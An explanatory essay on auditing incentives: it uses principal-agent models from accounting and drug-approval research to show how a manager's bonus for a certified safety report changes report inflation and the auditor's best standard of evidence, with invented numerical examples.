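# How strict an auditor should be when the manager's pay depends on the reported safety level

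## Who reports, who certifies, and what does strictness mean?

Many organisations pay managers partly according to the results those managers report. A chief executive earns a bonus when annual profit passes a target, and a plant director may earn one when the safety figures look good. Because the manager often prepares the figures too, owners and regulators usually bring in an outside auditor to examine the report and either certify it or refuse. Economists and accounting researchers have modelled this arrangement for decades, and some have asked how strict the auditor should be as the pay at stake grows. Nearly all of these models concern profit. Outsiders also review safety claims, such as an AI developer's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), but results proved for profit may not hold for safety.

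The models have three parties. The owner bears the consequences of the actual outcome. In models of profit the owner is the shareholders, and in most questions of safety it is the public. The manager writes the report, and her pay depends on it. The auditor examines the report and decides whether to certify it.

The example used throughout is a manager whose system must reach a required level of safety. Half of such systems reach it. The manager knows whether hers does, but nobody else can tell without investigating. If she reports that her system meets the level and the auditor certifies her report, she gets a bonus s, say $100,000, on top of her salary. Otherwise she gets only her salary. Inflation means reporting a better result than the true one, and the rate of inflation, b, is the chance that a manager whose system falls short reports that it passes.

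### Why owners pay for a reported result

An owner cannot see much of a manager's effort, and a good result may come from luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard, which arises when one party takes an action that matters to another party who cannot observe it. If the owner could watch the manager at work, a bonus would be of little use, because the owner could pay a fixed wage for doing the job properly.

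Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out the standard model. The manager chooses an effort e and the owner sees a result x = e + ε, where ε stands for luck and errors of measurement. Paying the manager a share of x makes her work harder. It also makes her income depend on luck, and a manager who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. In the simplest version, where pay rises in a straight line with x, the best share is

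1 / (1 + rσ²c)

where r measures the manager's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of ε, and c is the rate at which additional effort becomes more burdensome. If r and c both equal 1, a variance of 1 gives a share of one half, and a variance of 4 gives one fifth. The formula applies to any result that the owner can measure. A year without accidents may owe a good deal to luck, so on this reasoning alone a safety bonus should probably be weaker than a profit bonus.

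Holmström considers manipulation as well as noise. The manager can raise the measure either by useful work or by manipulation, which is worth nothing to the owner. Suppose a unit of either activity adds one unit to the measure, and each activity costs the manager half the square of the amount she does. If she receives a share a of the measured result, she does a units of each. The useful work is worth a, the two activities together cost a², and the surplus a − a² is greatest when a is one half. At a share of 1, which would be ideal if manipulation were impossible, the surplus is zero.

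Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, an American bank where some managers under tight sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. He reports that the accounts brought in about $2.6 million and that the bank paid $185 million in penalties. He also suggests that pressure for measurable results at BP's exploration arm probably helped cause the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, because it is hard to monitor how closely staff follow safety rules. An owner who worries about this kind of neglect can weaken the rewards for output, or measure safety as well as possible and pay for that too. The manager in the running case is paid in the second way.

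Holmström's owner at least sees x, but here the owner sees only what the manager claims. Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, worked out the best pay contract for this situation, with profit as the result. They concluded that no contract based on reported profit can make a manager both maximise profit and report it honestly, so an efficient contract tolerates some exaggeration. If a manager's pay is the same whatever she reports, she has no reason to lie, but her pay gives her no reason to work either. To make her work, pay must rise with the report, which also rewards exaggeration. Crocker and Slemrod assume that a tiny exaggeration does her almost no harm and that the harm grows with the exaggeration, so she always exaggerates a little.

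Selling the manager the whole firm would remove her reason to misreport, since she would have no one else to deceive. Crocker and Slemrod rule this out because she cannot afford the firm. The solution seems even less promising for safety, because buying the firm would not transfer to her the harm that an accident would do to strangers.

In *Incentive Compensation and the Quality of Disclosure*, Singh (2003) argued that when pay depends on reported profit, a manager may respond to stronger incentives by working less, and that owners need third-party verification if they want both effort and reliable reports. Holmström's informativeness principle gives a more general reason for verification. An additional signal helps an owner write a better contract exactly when it adds to what the owner already knows about the manager's actions. An auditor who sometimes catches inflated reports meets this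 test, however noisy his findings are, but one who certifies every report does not.

### Three things that "strict" can mean

People may mean quite different things when they call an auditor strict, and the models' results depend on which of those things changes.

The strictness that matters most below is the strength of the evidence an auditor demands before he certifies. Two auditors can run the same tests on the same system, see the same ambiguous findings and reach opposite decisions because one demands stronger evidence. The accounting literature often calls this auditor conservatism. *Auditor Conservatism, Incentive Compensation, and the Quality of Financial Reporting* (Singh and Larkin, 2015) models the trade-off this creates for profit reports. A more conservative auditor certifies fewer inflated reports but also rejects more of the accurate ones.

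The auditor can err by certifying an inflated report (a false certification) or by refusing an accurate one (a false refusal). With the same evidence, he can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of public companies in the United States, describes an error similar to a false refusal in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. It uses the term "incorrect rejection" when a sample indicates a material misstatement in an account that has none. The board treats this risk as a matter of audit efficiency, which makes sense if the auditor's first suspicion merely leads to more testing. In the running case, however, the refusal is final, and a manager who made her system safe and reported it truthfully loses $100,000.

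Audit effort is how hard the auditor looks. It is separate from strictness, since an auditor can refuse most reports after a cursory look. *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2016) measures effort by the chance that the auditor discovers the true result, and assumes that his cost rises with the square of that chance. *The Interrelation between Audit Quality and Managerial Reporting Choices and Its Effects* (Patterson, Smith and Tiras, 2018) similarly defines audit quality as the chance that the auditor detects a manager's bias. In both papers the reports concern profit, and the auditor weighs the cost of looking against the penalty he faces if somebody later exposes an error he missed. Better evidence takes time and money to gather, but it lets an auditor reduce both kinds of error at once, which a stricter standard of evidence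 cannot do.

The standard itself can also be strict. Whoever sets the rules may raise the pass mark, the score a system must reach for certification, without changing how hard the auditor works or how sure the auditor wants to be. The accounting term "conservatism" can be confusing here because it can also describe the accounting rule. *Optimal conservatism with earnings manipulation* (Bertomeu, Darrough and Xue, 2017) uses it in that sense. In its model, which again concerns profit, a more conservative rule makes favourable earnings rarer, so the owner has to offer steeper pay to get the same effort, which leads to more manipulation. This result doesn't require the auditor to be strict or lenient.

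### How far the manager inflates

Suppose a manager's system falls short, and achieving a chance b of producing a favourable report costs her vb²/2, where v is a fixed amount of money that measures how hard it is to inflate the report. Ewert and Wagenhofer use this cost to represent the labour of finding opportunities, the risk to her reputation and her discomfort at behaving unethically. Crocker and Slemrod's version also includes the work of hiding what she did and the penalties she can expect. For a safety report, she might hunt for a test that the system happens to pass, or explain away a bad incident.

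An inflated report earns the bonus only if the auditor certifies it. Call the chance of that β (beta). The manager's expected gain from inflating at rate b is

sβb − vb²/2

A small increase in b adds sβ to her expected bonus for each unit of b and adds vb to her costs. She therefore increases b until the two are equal, which gives

b = sβ/v

provided that v is large enough to keep b below 1. In words, a larger bonus raises the rate of inflation, and a stricter auditor, who lets fewer inflated reports through, lowers it. Inflation disappears only if the bonus is zero or no inflated report ever passes. The reason is the one that Crocker and Slemrod's argument relies on: the first small step costs almost nothing.

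Let v be $200,000, so that a manager would have to spend $100,000 to be certain of a favourable report. If the bonus is $100,000 and the auditor certifies 40 per cent of inflated reports, b is 0.2. Suppose the same auditor refuses 10 per cent of accurate reports. The table covers 1,000 systems, of which 500 fall short, and changes first the bonus and then the auditor. The error rates are invented for illustration.

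| | Bonus s | β | Rate of inflation b | Inflated reports | False certifications | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Doubled bonus, same auditor | $200,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 50 |
| Original bonus, stricter auditor | $100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 120 |

Doubling the bonus doubles the number of false certifications. Halving β cuts them by three quarters, because fewer managers try to inflate their reports and fewer of those who try succeed. However, the stricter auditor also refuses 24 per cent of the accurate reports (last column).

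The stricter auditor hurts the owner as well as honest managers, because the bonus was meant to reward real safety. Under the original auditor, a manager with a safe system can expect $90,000, and one with an unsafe system can expect $4,000 after her costs, so making the system safe is worth $86,000 to her. Under the stricter auditor, the two figures are $76,000 and $1,000, and the difference shrinks to $75,000. With these error rates, the stricter auditor improves the certificates but weakens the manager's incentive to make the system safe. With other error rates, that incentive could grow instead.

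Readers cannot replace the auditor by discounting what managers tell them, because they don't know which reports are inflated. Anyone who knows s, v and β can work out that 100 of the 600 favourable reports are inflated at the starting point, but not which 100. A similar difficulty arises in Patterson and colleagues' model, where the penalty for bias deters some managers more than others and outsiders cannot see how much it deters each one. Neither the auditor nor the stock market can then subtract the bias and recover the true profit.

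The formula comes from Ewert and Wagenhofer's model of profit reports, where β depends on more factors. A public body checks some reports after the audit and exposes an inflated one with probability f, in which case the manager must repay her bonus. If the firm's internal accounts are never wrong about a bad year, an inflated report survives both checks with probability (1 − g)(1 − f). If the auditor finds the truth half the time and the public check exposes one inflated report in five, β is 0.4, as in the table.

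If the internal accounts can be wrong, the manager may see a poor figure for a year that was in fact good, and inflate it. An auditor who then discovers the true result lets the report stand, and the manager keeps her bonus. Ewert and Wagenhofer show that when this is likely enough, and the public check is strong enough, closer auditing makes inflation more attractive. The claim that a stricter auditor lowers b is therefore safe only where "stricter" means that fewer inflated reports end in a bonus. It does mean that in the running case, where the manager knows the truth about her system.

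Each row of the table also takes the auditor's behaviour as given. A real auditor will often know what the manager stands to earn, and in Patterson and colleagues' model he looks harder when her pay depends more heavily on reported profit. But he could look harder without demanding stronger evidence, and demanding it leads to more false refusals, which he may or may not care about. We still have to say how his demand for evidence changes when s rises, and where the two sides settle. The manager chooses b based on how strict she expects the auditor to be, and his strictness depends on how much inflation he expects from her.

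## How strict should the auditor be, and how does higher pay change that?

The auditor's best standard of evidence depends on how many of the favourable reports he receives are inflated, and the manager's bonus affects that number. Suppose his tests give each system a single score, which averages 2 for safe systems and 0 for unsafe ones. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about one unsafe system in six scores above 1, and about one safe system in six scores below 1. The auditor certifies a favourable report if the score is above a threshold t, so a higher t means he is stricter.

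Suppose also that a false certification is four times as bad as a false refusal. This weight is invented, like the other numbers in the example.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose 500 of 1,000 systems are safe and the rate of inflation b is 0.2. The 500 managers with safe systems report truthfully, and 100 of the other 500 inflate their reports. Before the auditor looks at a score, the odds that a favourable report is accurate are therefore 500 to 100, or 5 to 1. In general, they are 1 to b.

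The auditor should certify when the odds that the report is accurate rather than inflated are better than 4 to 1. Certifying an inflated report does four times as much harm as refusing to certify an accurate one, so the two risks balance at exactly 4 to 1.

The score then shifts the odds. With these bell curves, a score of x is e^(2x − 2) times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one. At a score of 1, halfway between the two averages, the factor is 1 and the auditor has learned nothing. At a score of 2 it is about 7.4. He multiplies the initial odds by this factor and certifies if the result exceeds 4:

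e^(2x − 2) / b > 4

Taking natural logarithms gives the threshold:

t = 1 + ½ ln(4b)

When b is 0.2, the auditor can certify a system that scores slightly below the halfway point, because the initial odds of 5 to 1 are better than the 4 to 1 he needs. When b is 0.6, the initial odds are only 5 to 3, and the score has to favour safety by a factor of 2.4. When b is 1, every manager reports a safe system whether she has one or not, so her report is worthless as evidence and the score alone has to favour safety by a factor of 4.

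The bonus affects the formula only through b, which equals sβ/v by the manager's condition from the previous section. Here β is the chance that an inflated report passes, and v measures how hard it is to inflate. If a second manager earns ten times the bonus but finds inflation ten times as hard, the auditor should hold both managers to the same threshold. *Misreporting, Optimal Incentives, and Auditing* lists similar factors for profit reports. In that model, whether a company adopts a system that overstates its profits depends on what the system costs to run, how likely auditors are to detect it, the fines, and how sensitive pay is to performance.

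The table shows the auditor's best threshold at three rates of inflation. The last column is the bonus that would produce each rate if v is still $200,000 (for b = 1, the smallest such bonus). The gap is a safe system's chance of getting a certificate minus an unsafe system's chance.

| Rate of inflation b | Threshold t | Inflated reports certified | Accurate reports refused | Unsafe systems certified | Gap | Bonus s |
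|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 18.7% | 13.3% | 3.7% | 0.83 | $214,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 7.5% | 28.7% | 4.5% | 0.67 | $1.59 million |
| 1 | 1.69 | 4.5% | 37.9% | 4.5% | 0.58 | $4.42 million |

As inflation rises from 0.2 to 1, the auditor becomes stricter, so false certifications rise only from 3.7 to 4.5 per cent of all unsafe systems and then level off. The stricter standard hurts managers with safe systems, because the auditor refuses about one accurate report in eight in the first row and more than one in three in the last.

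The bonus has to rise about 7.5-fold to move inflation, b, from 0.2 to 0.6, because inflation triples and each inflated report is about 2.5 times less likely to pass (3 × 2.5 = 7.5).

The manager's incentive to make her system safe still grows. In the first row, a safe system is worth $181,000 more to her than an unsafe one, after subtracting what she would spend on inflating the reported safety level. In the second row, it is worth $1.10 million more. The incentive grows about sixfold while the bonus grows 7.5-fold, so the owner gets less incentive per dollar of bonus.

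The auditor could avoid most of the extra refusals by testing more. Running four times as many independent tests of the same quality would halve the standard deviation of the average score. Even with the bonus at $1.59 million, b would then settle at about 0.2, and he would refuse only 2 per cent of accurate reports. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on their price, which the threshold formula leaves out.

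### How much worse is a false certification?

Some models treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad for the auditor. Antle and Nalebuff (1991) assumed this in a model of negotiations between auditors and clients, and concluded that auditors are not conservative, despite their reputation. McCracken (2002), in *An Extension of Anile and Nallebuff's Conservatism and Auditor‐Client Negotiations*, assumed instead that one kind of mistake is worse for the auditor than the other.

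How the auditor weighs the two mistakes makes a large difference in the running case. If the bonus stays at $214,000 but he counts both mistakes equally, his threshold falls to 0.46 and he refuses only 6 per cent of accurate reports. The rate of inflation settles at 0.34, and 11 per cent of unsafe systems get a certificate, compared with 3.7 per cent when he counts a false certification as four times worse.

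A weight of 4 may be far too low for safety reports. If a certified system can kill people, a false certification might easily be 100 times as bad as a false refusal. At a weight of 100, the auditor refuses 40 per cent of accurate reports when the manager's bonus is $214,000 and 58 per cent when it is $1.59 million. An auditor who weighs the harm properly may therefore turn away most safe systems, unless he has much better evidence than in the example.

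Higher pay does not make every auditor stricter. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) models an auditor who has a preferred value X for a figure in a company's financial statements. He loses (r − X)² if he accepts a reported figure r, and a fixed amount (π^R)² if he rejects it, so he accepts any figure within π^R of X. A manager who knew X would report X + π^R, the highest figure he would accept, however steeply her pay rose with the report. The auditor's tolerance does not depend on her pay, because he already knows which figure he prefers. The auditor in the running case, however, has to infer the truth partly from the manager's report, which is weaker evidence when she has more to gain from lying.

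### Standards that follow the reward

Researchers who study drug approval have worked on a closely related problem, with a regulator in the auditor's place and a drug company in the manager's. Their models concern whether a drug works, not profit or safety reports. The company does not falsify anything, but it can pay for a trial of a drug that it knows or suspects is useless, hoping the drug passes by luck, which corresponds to a manager inflating a report.

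*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A trial costs $10 million, and the regulator's test passes 5 per cent of ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to receive only $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial, and every approved drug is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average and runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs would then be ineffective. If the regulator passes only 0.5 per cent of ineffective drugs, the company again loses money on average by running the trial.

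To keep such companies out, the regulator has to hold the rate of false approvals below the cost of a trial divided by the reward. That limit is 10 per cent for a reward of $100 million and 1 per cent for a reward of $1 billion, so a tenfold reward requires a tenfold stricter test. The auditor in the table tightens much less, becoming only 2.5 times less likely to pass an inflated report when the bonus rises 7.5-fold. The responses differ because a company has to spend $10 million before it has any chance of approval, while the manager loses almost nothing by starting to inflate. A strict enough test can therefore keep out every ineffective drug, but no threshold makes the manager completely honest, so the auditor can only balance the errors that remain.

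Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, consider companies that are unsure whether their drugs work. The regulator publishes her standard in advance and may not change it afterwards. Since a trial is expensive, she learns something about a company's private opinion of its drug when it decides to run one. On the figures above, with a reward of $100 million and a 5 per cent rate of false approvals, a company that cares only about its average profit will apply only if it thinks the chance that the drug is ineffective is 93 per cent or less. With a reward of $1 billion, it will apply however poor it thinks the drug is, so the regulator learns nothing from its application. The manager's report likewise becomes uninformative as b approaches 1.

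Shi and colleagues also consider risk-averse companies, which are less willing to gamble on a doubtful drug. They credit Tetenov, who introduced this kind of model, with first tying the permitted rate of false approvals to the ratio of cost to profit.

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, count both false approvals and effective drugs that go unapproved, including those whose makers never apply because the test is too strict for the money at stake. A regulator who considered only false approvals would have little reason to stop tightening the test. In their model, the regulator sets a p-value threshold, the highest rate at which she will let a drug no better than existing treatments pass by chance. The company then decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to enrol.

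Hossain and colleagues show that there is a critical threshold at which a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even. If the regulator is stricter than this, no company with an inferior drug applies, so tightening further prevents no false approvals and only loses effective drugs. Her best threshold is therefore never stricter than the critical one, and it may be more lenient if she cares a good deal about false refusals.

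The critical threshold is stricter when the reward is larger. Using rough public figures for costs and revenues, Hossain and colleagues find that the common p-value threshold of 0.05 is about right for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines with median revenue, the three categories they examined. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2. The usual threshold may therefore deter companies from developing effective drugs that would earn less, including drugs for rare diseases.

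One objection is that a looser general standard would tempt companies to seek approval for ineffective drugs that could earn much more. Hossain and colleagues reply that the market and later surveillance would usually expose such a drug before it earned that much. This reply is reasonable if the main harm is wasted money, but it is much weaker for safety, because an accident may be what exposes the problem.

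### Can higher pay reduce effort?

In the running case, the auditor's response makes each dollar of bonus less effective, but a larger bonus still gives the manager more reason to make her system safe. Singh and Larkin reach a more worrying conclusion about profit reports. They find that when the auditor adjusts his stance to the manager's incentives, tying pay more closely to reported performance can tie it less closely to actual performance, in which case managers work less.

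An owner can write only the first of the two links into a contract, which fixes how much the manager gets for a certified good report. Her reason to work is the difference between her expected pay after a good result and after a bad one. Inflation narrows that difference by letting some bad results earn the bonus, and false refusals narrow it by denying the bonus to some good results. In the running case, the difference in her expected bonus is s multiplied by the gap in the table, so it shrinks only if the gap falls by a larger proportion than the bonus rises.

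The table illustrates the auditor's trade-off, but it is not Singh and Larkin's model and cannot reproduce their first finding at any bonus. Between the first two rows, the bonus rises 7.5-fold and the gap falls by about a fifth. Other bonuses give the same direction, because the manager inflates more only if her expected bonus for an inflated report, sβ, has risen despite the stricter auditor. A higher threshold always cuts an inflated report's chance of passing by a larger proportion than an accurate report's. Between the first two rows, these chances fall by 60 per cent and 18 per cent respectively. So when sβ rises, the expected bonus for an accurate report must rise by more.

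Higher pay can therefore reduce effort only if something breaks this chain. Suppose the owner raises the bonus by a quarter, from $214,000 to $267,000. If the auditor follows the formula, b rises to 0.23 and he refuses 15 per cent of accurate reports instead of 13 per cent. The manager's gain from making her system safe still rises, from $181,000 to $223,000.

If the auditor overreacts and refuses more than about 32 per cent of accurate reports, her gain falls below the original $181,000. That refusal rate would take a threshold of about 1.53, which is stricter than the formula prescribes even when b is 0.6.

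Auditors can overreact when a client fails. In *Auditor conservatism, audit quality, and real consequences for clients*, Hall, Judd and Sunder studied how auditors treated their other clients after one failed. They conclude that the auditors' first response across all their clients may have been too conservative, and that the surviving client banks had to restrict their lending as a result. A rise in managers' pay is less alarming than a bankruptcy, so it is unclear whether auditors would respond to it the same way.

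Effort can also fall when the auditor makes no mistake. Suppose the larger bonus makes it worthwhile for the manager to disguise an unsafe system, for instance by finding out which tests the auditor runs and preparing the system for them. Disguised systems then score 1 on average instead of 0, which weakens the auditor's evidence and changes his best threshold to 1.5 + ln(4b). With the bonus at $267,000, b settles at 0.31 and the threshold at 1.72. He now refuses 39 per cent of accurate reports and still certifies 23 per cent of inflated ones. The manager's gain from making her system safe drops to $153,000, although the owner is offering her a quarter more. These figures leave out the cost of the disguise, but including it would not reverse the result, because even a manager with a safe system can now expect a bonus of only $163,000.

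Overreaction and disguise are additions to the running case. Singh and Larkin focus mainly on the auditor's trade-off between the two errors and how it interacts with the level of pay. But in all of these cases, the manager makes less effort because the certificate follows the true result less closely, and the owner may not be able to fix that by offering a larger bonus.

Povel and Strobl (2019) show why false refusals matter. In their model, a firm pays its manager according to the firm's eventual value and an earlier signal, which she may manipulate. Both are noisy measures of her effort. A manager who worked hard may be unlucky and get a bad signal, and the firm can gain by letting her turn it into a good one, because her pay then reflects her work more accurately. This result concerns firm value, and it depends on the manipulation coming from managers who worked hard. A manager with a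 safe system and a misleadingly bad test result is in the same position. If the auditor refuses everyone who tries to explain away a bad test, he will penalise her along with the managers who are hiding something.

### Why a stricter auditor can still improve measurement

Singh and Larkin also find that conservatism among auditors improves the measurement of performance. The earlier table, where the gap shrinks as the auditor gets stricter, need not conflict with this finding, because the bonus and the rate of inflation also rise from row to row. To isolate the effect of strictness, the next table holds the bonus at $214,000 and changes only the threshold. Each manager knows the threshold and inflates her report as much as is profitable for her.

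| Threshold t | Rate of inflation b | Accurate reports refused | Gap | Certified systems that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (certifies every favourable report) | 1 | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.53 | 2.3% | 0.71 | 79% |
| 0.89 | 0.20 | 13.3% | 0.83 | 95.9% |
| 1.69 | 0.05 | 37.9% | 0.62 | 99.6% |

If the auditor certifies everything, every manager claims to have a safe system and the certificates are worthless. The manager collects $214,000 whether or not her system is safe, so making it safe gains her only the $100,000 she would otherwise spend on inflating her report. Raising the threshold to 0.89 increases that gain to $181,000 and also improves the figures in the last two columns.

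Beyond that point the last two columns diverge. At a threshold of 1.69 a certificate is almost perfectly reliable, which suits a customer who deals only with certified systems. But it has become a worse guide for the owner, who uses it to decide which managers to reward, because more than a third of the managers with safe systems get no bonus.

In the running case, Singh and Larkin's second finding holds when the auditor starts out lenient. If the owner wants to reward safety, it stops holding well before the auditor reaches maximum strictness. Bertomeu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about conservatism in the accounting rule rather than in the auditor. For profit, they find an intermediate level of conservatism is best, because the owner has to balance getting effort from the manager against limiting manipulation. The best level is higher where enforcement is stronger.

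## Does the auditor's response cancel the extra inflation?

In the threshold table, inflation rose with the bonus even though the auditor became stricter. That auditor could change only how much evidence he demanded. Ewert and Wagenhofer model audits of profit reports in which the auditor can also increase his effort. They find that a larger bonus raises both inflation and audit effort in equilibrium, so the auditor offsets only part of the increase in inflation.

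### The order of play

The owner first offers the manager a contract and hires an auditor for a fixed fee. The manager then decides whether to work hard, and hard work makes a good result more likely. At the end of the year, the firm's accounts produce a good or bad signal, which only the manager sees at first. The signal can be wrong in either direction, and she does not know the true result.

If the signal is bad, the manager can still try to report a good result, and she succeeds with probability b. Inflation here means reporting a better result than the accounts show. Because the accounts can be wrong, an inflated report is occasionally true.

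The auditor receives the report and decides how hard to investigate. With probability g he discovers both the accounting signal and the true result, and makes the manager correct the report if it is false. Otherwise he certifies it as it stands. He therefore never refuses an accurate report and has no standard of evidence to set. The owner then pays the manager according to the certified report.

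In the last stage, enforcement, a public body discovers with probability f what the accounts originally showed, but it never learns the true result. If the certified report differs from the original accounts, the public body alleges an error. An auditor who found the truth can end the case by producing his evidence. If he has no evidence, the manager repays her bonus, and the firm and the auditor both bear costs, such as fines and lost reputation.

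The best contract pays a bonus s for a certified good report and nothing for a bad one, so the manager never understates a good signal. The auditor does not examine bad reports, because enforcement can never penalize him over one. He risks a penalty only if the accounts show a bad signal, the manager succeeds in reporting a good one, the auditor fails to find the truth, and the public body finds the discrepancy.

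### How the manager and the auditor respond to each other

Let h be the chance that a bad signal hides a good result. The manager's best rate of inflation is

b = (s/v)[(1 − g)(1 − f) + gh]

This is the earlier condition b = sβ/v, where β is the expression in square brackets, the chance that an inflated report earns the manager a bonus she can keep. The term (1 − g)(1 − f) covers inflation that the auditor and the public body both miss. The term gh covers reports where the auditor finds the truth and it is good. She then keeps the bonus whatever the public body finds, because the auditor can prove that her report is right.

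Finding the truth with probability g costs the auditor kg²/2, where k is a fixed amount of money, and an enforcement action costs him C. If a share i of the good reports he receives is inflated, his expected penalty is i(1 − g)fC. A small increase in g adds kg to his costs for each unit of g and takes ifC off his expected penalty. He looks harder until the two are equal, which gives

g = i × f × C/k

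The auditor has no reason to look, and so does nothing, if no reports are inflated, if nobody checks afterwards or if the penalty is zero. The share of good reports that are inflated, i, depends on the inflation rate, b. When good and bad signals are equally common, i is b/(1 + b), so an inflation rate of 0.2 means that one good report in six is inflated.

Neither party sees the other's choice in advance, so each acts on what it expects the other to choose. Ewert and Wagenhofer prove that only one pair of values for b and g makes both expectations correct if f is strictly between 0 and 1.

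### What happens when the bonus doubles

As an invented example, suppose that good and bad signals are equally common, that the result is actually good in one of every ten cases with a bad signal, and that the public body finds half of all discrepancies. Let v be $200,000, as before, and C and k both be $1 million. The table covers 1,000 firms, 500 of which have bad signals.

| | Bonus $100,000 | Bonus $200,000, auditor's effort unchanged | Bonus $200,000, auditor responds |
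|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of inflation b | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Audit effort g | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Inflated reports | 116 | 231 | 219 |
| Of these, reports where the auditor misses the truth | 105 | 210 | 186 |

The auditor searches much harder, but this offsets only about a tenth of the rise in inflation. It offsets a little over a fifth of the rise in inflated reports that go undetected, because he catches more of the inflated reports as well as deterring a few. The owner pays for the extra work through the audit fee, which rises in the example from about $55,000 to $101,000. Ewert and Wagenhofer assume that auditors compete for clients, so the fee just covers the auditor's effort and expected penalties.

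The auditor can't cancel all of the extra inflation, because it is his only reason to put in extra effort. If he pushed b back to 0.23, the share of inflated reports would be the same as before the bonus doubled, so his best effort would again be 0.09. But at that effort, a manager with $200,000 at stake inflates at a rate of 0.46.

An auditor who could commit to finding the truth 67 per cent of the time would hold b at 0.23 despite the larger bonus. But once managers had adjusted, he would want to cut back, because he would be spending far more than the remaining inflation justified. Ewert and Wagenhofer note that a more elaborate contract, which also pays the manager according to what she says the accounts showed, could remove inflation altogether, in which case the auditor would stop looking.

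The argument also depends on the auditor's costs rising. In Ewert and Wagenhofer's model, each additional point of detection costs him more than the last, so he needs to expect more inflation before he will supply it. If every percentage point cost the same $939, he would be equally content with any level of effort when b was 0.23. After the bonus doubled, the only stable outcome would be a detection rate of 67 per cent, which would keep inflation exactly where it was. The simplest inspection models assume constant costs like these, which is why a harsher penalty in those models makes the inspector look less often but doesn't change the offence rate. Real audits probably lie somewhere between the two, because an auditor can repeat a routine test at roughly constant cost, but finding what the manager has tried to hide gets increasingly expensive.

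A heavier penalty on the auditor makes his response stronger. If C is $4 million instead of $1 million, doubling the bonus raises b from 0.19 to 0.31. The auditor's response then cancels about a third of the extra inflation, so inflation still rises by about two thirds.

### When enforcement crowds out auditing

So far f has been fixed at 0.5. The next table holds the bonus at $100,000 and C at $1 million, and changes only the strength of enforcement.

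| Enforcement f | Rate of inflation b | Audit effort g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Stronger enforcement always reduces inflation, but it increases audit effort only up to a point. When enforcement is weak, strengthening it makes the auditor more likely to be penalized for a mistake, so he looks harder. When it is already strong, the manager is so reluctant to inflate that the auditor has little left to find, and strengthening it further makes him reduce his effort. Ewert and Wagenhofer show that audit effort always peaks at some level of f between one half and 1. In the example, the peak is at about 0.55.

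This matters mainly because the public body in the model only compares the report with the accounts, while the auditor can also discover that the accounts are wrong. If f is 1, every report matches the accounts and includes all their honest mistakes. Some bad years are then reported as good without any manipulation, and nobody corrects the errors.

Inflation forces the owner to offer a larger bonus, which then causes more inflation. Suppose a manager will work hard only if she expects to be $75,000 better off with a good signal than with a bad one. With no auditor and no enforcement, the owner has to offer $100,000, because a manager with a bad signal can expect to gain $25,000 by inflating, after her costs. If she needs a difference of $100,000, the bonus has to be $200,000, and at that bonus every manager with a bad signal reports a good one.

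Perfect enforcement brings the first of these bonuses back down to $75,000. An intermediate level can lower it further if the accounts sometimes show a bad year as good, because at that level the auditor is working and catches some of those years too. His corrections tie the manager's pay more closely to the true result, so the owner gets the same effort with a smaller bonus. Ewert and Wagenhofer conclude that the necessary bonus is smallest at some level of enforcement below 1.

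Besides the bonus, the owner pays the audit fee and bears his own losses when the public body finds an error. Both of these costs are zero when enforcement is absent or perfect, and positive in between. Perfect enforcement is always better for the owner than none, but a moderate increase can leave him worse off. In one of Ewert and Wagenhofer's examples, the owner finds it worthwhile to pay for hard work only when f is below 0.12 or above 0.73. Between those levels, he stops offering the bonus and the manager stops working hard.

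The auditor in this model looks only out of fear of enforcement. Ewert and Wagenhofer acknowledge that inspections of audit firms and lawsuits by investors also motivate auditors, and they expect these to set a minimum level of effort without changing the pattern. Safety auditors have a further motive, since an accident can expose a false certification even if no public body ever looks. An accident also reveals something about the true result, which the public body in the model does not. That should limit crowding out where accidents are frequent and easy to trace to their causes, but it offers little protection against a rare disaster.

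The public body's budget also fixes f, whatever the auditor does. In *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a stakeholder does the later check. She chooses how intensively to verify the auditor's work, and she verifies less when she expects him to work harder. Giving the auditor more to lose still raises his effort in that model, but it also leads her to verify less.

Even the finding that stronger enforcement always reduces inflation depends on who else is checking. *Deterrence of financial misreporting when public and private enforcement strategically interact* models a public agency and an investor who can bring a costly lawsuit. In that model, making private lawsuits more effective always deters misreporting, but strengthening the public agency can make misreporting worse because the investor leaves more of the work to the agency. Both papers concern financial reports, but a similar risk seems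 plausible wherever several parties could check the same safety claim and each would prefer that another did it.

### When more auditing leads to more inflation

The exception mentioned earlier, where closer auditing makes inflation more attractive, is easier to see when the terms in the manager's equation are rearranged:

b = (s/v)[(1 − f) + gT], where T = h − (1 − f)

If the auditor misses the truth, the manager keeps the bonus from an inflated report with probability 1 − f. If he finds the truth, she keeps it with probability h. T is the second probability minus the first, or h − (1 − f). When T is negative, the manager is better off if the auditor misses the truth, so more audit effort lowers inflation. When T is positive, she is better off if he finds it, so more audit effort raises inflation.

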